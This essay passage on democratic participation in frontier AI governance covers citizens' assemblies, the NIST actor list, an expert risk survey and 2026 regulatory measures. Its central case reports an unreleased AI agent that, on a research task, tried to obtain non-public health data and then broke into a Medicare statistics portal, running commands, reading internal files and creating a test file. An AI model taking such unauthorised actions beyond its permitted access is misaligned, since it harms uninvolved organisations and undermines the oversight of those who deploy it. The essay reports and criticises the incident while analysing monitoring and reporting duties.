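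Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a fair defence of an imperfect first draft on matters that people can revisit, such as how chatbots should treat teenagers. But women in many countries had to wait more than a century for the correction, so the argument is weak for decisions that could be irreversible.

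Some organisers go further and use software to simulate the public. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a critique by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of simulations that replace citizens' voices with algorithmic imitations. A simulated villager might help an organiser test a questionnaire, but it can't refuse anything, so real villagers have no reason to feel bound by its consent.

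### Who sets the question, and who obeys the answer

The people who run an assembly can settle a good deal in advance by choosing its question. If members are asked "How fast should companies develop frontier AI?", they are not asked whether companies should develop it at all. The question "How can the world prevent an AI catastrophe?" doesn't prompt them to consider patients who are waiting for a cure. The choice of speakers matters just as much, because most members will know little about the subject when they arrive.

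Fortune (2023) published an early proposal for a global assembly on AI that tried to limit the organisers' influence by dividing up the work. The UN would commission the assembly, but separate groups would design and run it, and former members of citizens' assemblies would sit on the governing body. Organisers could also let companies and their critics each choose some of the speakers, allow members to rewrite the question, and give two halves of the assembly different versions of it. If the halves disagreed, that would show that the wording had influenced the result. These measures would not remove the organisers' influence, but few organisers of elections or treaties work under such strict rules.

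An assembly can also ask its question too early. If one had met on climate change in the early 1970s, its members might have worried mostly about smog, and politicians could have cited their conclusions for decades. An assembly's recommendations on AI should therefore expire after a year or two unless a new assembly renews them.

The more damaging objection is that governments can ignore the result, as they did in 2021. Landemore names Ireland and France as places that have tried such assemblies, with very different results. An Irish assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and the government held a referendum in 2018. Two thirds of voters agreed, which politicians could hardly disregard. In France, the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate depended on the president keeping his promise to pass them on "without filter", and he dropped or weakened many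 of them.

No one can call a global referendum, so an assembly on AI would be closer to the French case. Landemore compares the constitution she wants to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners have used to shame governments for decades. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips. Because shame takes time to work, the comparison is reasonable for slow problems, but shame would do little against a company that expected to finish a dangerous system within months.

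Public money may be a better way to give people influence over AI companies. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public. Companies could ignore the council only by giving up federal contracts that required one of the three. The plan covers a single country and would not affect a company that sells only to private customers. But it gives laypeople a decision that costs companies money to ignore, and a group of governments could adopt it together.

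Voters also can't hold an assembly's members to account by removing them, as they can with politicians, because the members go home when the assembly ends. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, sees this as an advantage. In an interview on Stefanotti's podcast, she argued that members who can't be re-elected don't have to raise campaign money, please lobbyists or think only as far as the next election. This would help with the short-termism that Nathan and Hyams's officials described.

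Members of the assembly could still be bribed or threatened. An AI company worth a trillion dollars could easily afford to make a thousand people rich, and some governments could easily frighten a member's family. Secret ballots, short terms and selection shortly before the assembly meets would all help. How strong these safeguards need to be depends on what the assembly can do. If it only advises, a corrupt or foolish recommendation does limited harm, because governments can reject it and explain why. If it could permit a step that might kill everyone, no safeguard on a single group would be enough, so a second assembly and a large majority of governments should also have to agree.

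An assembly with power only to delay such a step would be less dangerous, since another assembly could lift the delay a year later. It could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they kept to them. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern even AI-assisted deliberation properly. A power to delay would give governments and assemblies a chance to practise working together before they have to rely on each other in a more serious situation.

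## Who decides at each stage of frontier AI

For most of a frontier AI system's development, the company building it makes the decisions, and outsiders know only what its staff choose to tell them. No citizens' assembly can yet delay such a system. This arrangement was easier to defend when an unfinished system stayed on the company's own computers. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into other organisations' computers while their makers were still training or testing them.

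### The usual pattern

The table shows roughly who does what at a large American developer.

| Stage | Who decides | Who is consulted | Who is mostly absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and funding | Executives, large investors, suppliers of computing power | Senior researchers, governments that want the investment | Laypeople, workers whose jobs the system might replace |
| Research and publication | Executives and research teams | A few outside experts, some users | Writers and artists whose work is in the training data |
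| Testing | The company's research and safety staff | Evaluators whom the company invites | Owners of computers that an agent might reach |
| Release | Executives, within whatever law applies | Evaluators, big customers, some regulators | People who will deal with the system without choosing to |
| Wide use | The company, its customers and users, then regulators and courts | Users who answer surveys | People in countries with little market or legal power |

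Funding explains much of the first row. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, point out that modern AI takes so many resources that breakthroughs come only from multinational companies or start-ups with wealthy backers. The provisional scheme lets laypeople share decisions about aims only when the funding is public, so it would exclude them from nearly all frontier AI at the stage where they have most to contribute. That rule is reasonable for a seed company choosing which wheat to breed, but much harder to defend when the product might endanger everyone, because the risk then gives people a claim to be heard, whoever is paying.

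People who live near a planned data centre have a little more influence. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a very large one on the outskirts of Sydney, and that AI companies in Australia face a growing local backlash, partly over the power data centres use. These residents are the closest thing frontier AI has to a host community. A planning objection can stop a data centre from being built, but it has no effect on what the company trains, and the company can build somewhere else.

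Writers and musicians have a stake in training because models learn from their work. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that in October 2026 arts and media organisations told an Australian parliamentary committee that a proposed "opt-out" rule might leave artists unpaid. The rule would let a company train on a song unless the artist objected. Companies had been training models for years by then, but the Australian government had already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law and told them to negotiate licences, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Requiring a licence gives a songwriter something close to a veto at the research stage, though only over her own songs and only where Australian law applies.

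Governments also take part as customers. They could use this position to influence how companies design their models, but Frazier complains that the American public has little or no oversight of the models its government is adopting.

### NIST's list of actors

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a broader range of participants, and names typical "AI actors" for each stage of a system's life. Planning and design involve executives, product managers, auditors, end users and the communities that the system will affect. While the system is being built and checked, the list narrows to data scientists, engineers, testing specialists and experts on the subject or the society concerned. Affected communities return once the system is operating, and the last stage adds the general public, policymakers and campaign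 groups. The Indian researchers proposed much the same hourglass pattern for participatory AI.

NIST's list shows who has a role, but not who has power. It includes both product managers and affected communities under planning, but only the product manager can postpone the launch. The list also starts with the design of a system, after somebody has decided to pay for it.

More fundamentally, the framework works best for a system with a known use. A hospital that wants software to read scans can invite radiologists and patients to help plan it. A company training a general-purpose model can't say which communities the model will affect, because customers will find thousands of uses for it, so the company could reasonably conclude that it has nobody in particular to invite.

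Limiting participation to a small group while a model is built and tested depends on the assumption that the system affects few outsiders until somebody deploys it. Although NIST advises companies to separate the people who build a model from those who check it, its list of participants for those stages does not include outsiders whose computers the model might break into.

### The Medicare portal

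Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

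OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
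|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
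| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cyber security officials learn of it |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The prime minister's office heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. Of those days, 83 passed before OpenAI sent its email, and the government's own slowness accounts for the other nine. For at least the last 29 days before the email, OpenAI knew about a hole in the portal that others might have found and used.

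Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the committee two explanations. He testified that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical counterparts, KBC reports. Both explanations are believable, and neither suggests bad faith. But as in Ortwin Renn's scheme, who took part depended on how somebody classified the problem. Because OpenAI classified it as technical, it was weeks before any minister had a chance to dispute that classification.

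Kwon accepted that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it. He also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, since criminals will use agents too, but it means that people who never agreed to the test would pay part of its cost.

The hearing, held 109 days after the breach, was OpenAI's first opportunity to account for itself in public to Australia's elected representatives. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The committee could still get answers about the delay and influence future law, but it could do nothing about the test.

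### Testing without a boundary

OpenAI said the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, but a news agency report in The Straits Times says the model was in training. Of the five stages used here, the breach therefore belongs to either research or testing. For Services Australia it was more like a release, because a system it had never heard of was acting on its server. The equivalent in the wheat project would be the bacterium leaving the greenhouse through a drain while the team was still measuring how fast it grew.

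The portal was one of several cases. Information Age reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents reached data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, but the company told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case like OpenAI's.

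The provisional scheme gives a host community a veto over testing. A veto is workable for a test in a field beside a village, but not for a test of an AI agent with internet access, because the hosts are then everyone who runs a website and no developer could ask them all. Isolating the test from the internet would protect them better, provided that someone outside the company can check that it is isolated. Some tests will need a live connection, and the developer should at least monitor those as they run and immediately tell the people affected.

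OpenAI now says it does this. An alarm sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and Kwon said this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days, although the alarm doesn't prevent breaches.

Checking old runs is harder. In October OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 specialised chips. Few regulators could afford to repeat that work, so they will probably have to inspect samples or rely on the company's word.

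### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts on AI largely agree that the people most exposed to it are not the ones who can make it safer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. Over three rounds, the 272 experts rated 24 risks, from fraud to AI-assisted weapons, and scored seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each group was to a risk and how responsible it was for dealing with that risk.

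AI users, and people affected by AI whether or not they use it, had typical vulnerability scores of 4 to 5. Affected people scored 2 to 3 for responsibility, and the experts rated users moderately responsible at most. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability and 4 to 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. The experts agreed most about extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those in the middle of the scale.

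Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch a moral hazard, because a developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. They add that the same mismatch exists in aviation, where passengers depend on engineers and regulators, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible reasons to take care. Comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

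These scores do not show that the public needs no say, because the study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A group with no power therefore gets a low score partly because it has no power. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This lack of power is a good reason not to blame Services Australia's patients for the breach, but it is also the problem that participation is meant to address.

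The panel was also made up of experts, so the study measured what specialists think about the public's exposure, not how much exposure the public would accept. That matters because the experts thought the danger was high. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if nobody took further precautions, and at about 12% with practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophic technology. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

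The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply chips, cloud computing and data, and gave them a vulnerability score of about 2 for most risks. This rating looks too lenient, because nobody can train a frontier model without their equipment. The draft treaty on superintelligence relies heavily on controlling chips for the same reason. These suppliers may be among the groups most able to stop a dangerous training run.

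### How the circle widened in 2026

More groups gained some access to decisions about frontier AI during 2026. The table gives the earliest stage at which each measure has much effect.

| Measure | Stage it reaches | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter on pacing (July) | Research | No |
| EU enforcement powers (from August) | Mostly release | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU |
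| Pledges to embed outside evaluators (September) | Research and testing | No |
| White House accord (September) | Company controls, potentially at any stage | No |
| US state audit laws | Mostly testing and release | Yes, for the developers they cover, once in force |
| Australia's planned AI regulator | Research onwards | Not until parliament passes a law |

Employees can see training runs that nobody else can, so the July letter on the pace of development came from people who know that pace unusually well. The letter doesn't oblige anyone to act, but its signatories have some bargaining power because companies compete hard for skilled staff.

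The evaluators' position could become stronger. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company might notice a breach during training, long before release. But an evaluator who had noticed the Medicare breach would have helped Services Australia only if the agreement with OpenAI allowed them to send a warning outside the company. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, most easily when the evaluator has found something embarrassing.

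The European Union's rules on general-purpose models are legally binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break them. The rules require developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. However, the law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased agent that broke into a European hospital's server might therefore not be covered, although computer crime laws could apply.

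State audit laws in the United States add another binding check. An audit is good at showing whether a company followed its written procedures, but less good at showing whether those procedures were adequate, particularly for kinds of accidents that nobody foresaw when writing them.

The White House accord addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may make good practice more common, but members of the public cannot go to court if a company ignores it.

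Australia intends to go further. On 10 November Albanese said his government had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review and would set up a regulator to oversee security throughout development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose "significant penalties". The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) describe the review as one of the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven incident, so it focused more on the response than on the test. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that, under the recommendations, officials need only consider a reporting rule, with no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Until a law passes, companies can decide whether to tell a victim, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

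A reporting duty would have removed most of the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency did not. It would not have shortened the previous 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their tests.

### The case against brakes

Some powerful people think these measures are already enough, or too much. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

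Zuckerberg has a fair point that a company willing to delay its own product doesn't need a regulator to force it, and its engineers know more about the product than a regulator would. A general slowdown would also delay useful systems, not just dangerous ones. But delaying a launch protects people only from dangers that begin at launch. The Medicare agent had not been released, so delaying its release would have made no difference to Services Australia.

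Frazier's more modest objection is to laws that assume AI won't change. A rule that applies to models with a certain number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) may soon cover the wrong ones. He would have legislators specify outcomes to achieve or prevent and let companies work out how. This is good advice for accidents that society can survive. But nobody can wait for a catastrophe to happen before acting, so the law would need to rely on some earlier sign of danger, which may have to be a rough one.

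Australian ministers take a position between the two camps. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said AI was "not a technology that we can run away from" but wanted independent assessment of the models. The government hopes AI companies will invest in Australia, which may make it regulate them less strictly. It must also satisfy a sceptical public. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the news of the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

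### Companies that consult the public

AI companies could answer that they already ask people what they want, but critics find much of this superficial. Rose, who worked on one such programme at Meta and is now at IBM, writes that many people saw the early efforts after ChatGPT's launch as "nice to have", and that organisations easily kept them separate from their main decisions. He has no obvious motive to criticise the programmes unfairly, and he remains hopeful about them, arguing that public input improves policy and rebuilds trust. He cites Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after new methods of consultation. But other events in those years, including a change of government and a pandemic, may also have affected trust, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise was due to consultation.

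Erman and Furendal argue that companies lack the right kind of authority, so better consultation wouldn't solve the problem. They start from the idea that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say on equal terms, directly or through others. It follows that people should help choose the goals of AI governance. Judging a policy only by whether it prevents bad outcomes ignores who set its goals. When companies talk about "democratising" AI, they often just mean letting more people use it.

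Erman and Furendal then distinguish three sorts of authority that organisations outside government can have. AI companies have epistemic authority, because others trust their judgement of the evidence, and market authority, because of their economic weight. Campaign groups and charities can have moral authority. None of these entitles an organisation to decide on other people's behalf. To be what they call a "democratic agent", an organisation needs authorisation to represent people, which OpenAI does not have. Voters can give this authorisation directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate it, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission.

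A company can still be an "agent of democracy" by strengthening values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion. OpenAI would do this by publishing its incidents promptly. But doing this well gives a company no more right to decide for others. Erman and Furendal add that a company's commitment to these values might only be "ethics washing", an attempt to win customers' trust.

The argument about who may make the final decision is persuasive, and it explains why asking 81,000 users about their hopes for AI gave them no control. It also suggests that governments could give the evaluators a mandate like the one they gave the Red Cross in the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. With such a mandate, and a duty to report to the public, the evaluators would no longer need permission from the companies they inspect.

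Authorisation by one country's voters, however, does not extend to people elsewhere. American voters elected a president who rejects brakes on AI, which gives him democratic authority to reject them for Americans but not for Australians, whose government's website an American company's agent broke into. Erman and Furendal's standard therefore counts against leaving frontier AI to any one elected government as well as to companies. The UN's Dialogue and Landemore's proposed assembly are attempts at wider authorisation, but neither can yet bind a developer.

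### Frazier's constitution council

Frazier proposes a council of laypeople, chosen by lottery, that would pick three constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow. Companies could use these constitutions to qualify for certain federal contracts. Frazier points out that no formal democratic oversight currently shapes these documents.

Members would choose constitutions but not write them, which makes the job realistic for people with three months' training. A member of the public would need 100,000 electronic signatures to submit a candidate constitution. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behaved and warn the council of any risks. If AI advanced so fast that a constitution became inadequate, the center could call the members back to amend it.

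If Congress created the council, it would have the delegated authority that companies lack. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal business, and he hopes private customers will come to prefer models that meet the same standard. But they might not, and the plan allows a company to sell an approved model to the government and a different one to everybody else.

The choice might also be narrow. Companies have the staff to write polished constitutions and the models to demonstrate them, so all three winners could easily be documents that companies were already using. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training materials. Reserving a place for a constitution from outside the industry and letting the industry's critics write part of the training would reduce this risk with few drawbacks. The council should also be able to reconvene itself, because a government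 body that answers to a president might not want to call it back.

Even with those changes, the council would influence only part of the research stage. It could say how a model should treat a patient or a voter, but it would not decide whether to train a more powerful model, how fast to train it, or whether an agent should have internet access during a test. Frazier says constitutions are very effective, and he may be right about finished products. But a constitution describes how developers intend a model to behave, and OpenAI says it never intended the Medicare breach.

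The plan is worth trying as a way to let laypeople choose the values of the AI systems their government buys. Even if the council had existed in June 2026, Services Australia would probably still have had to wait for the email.
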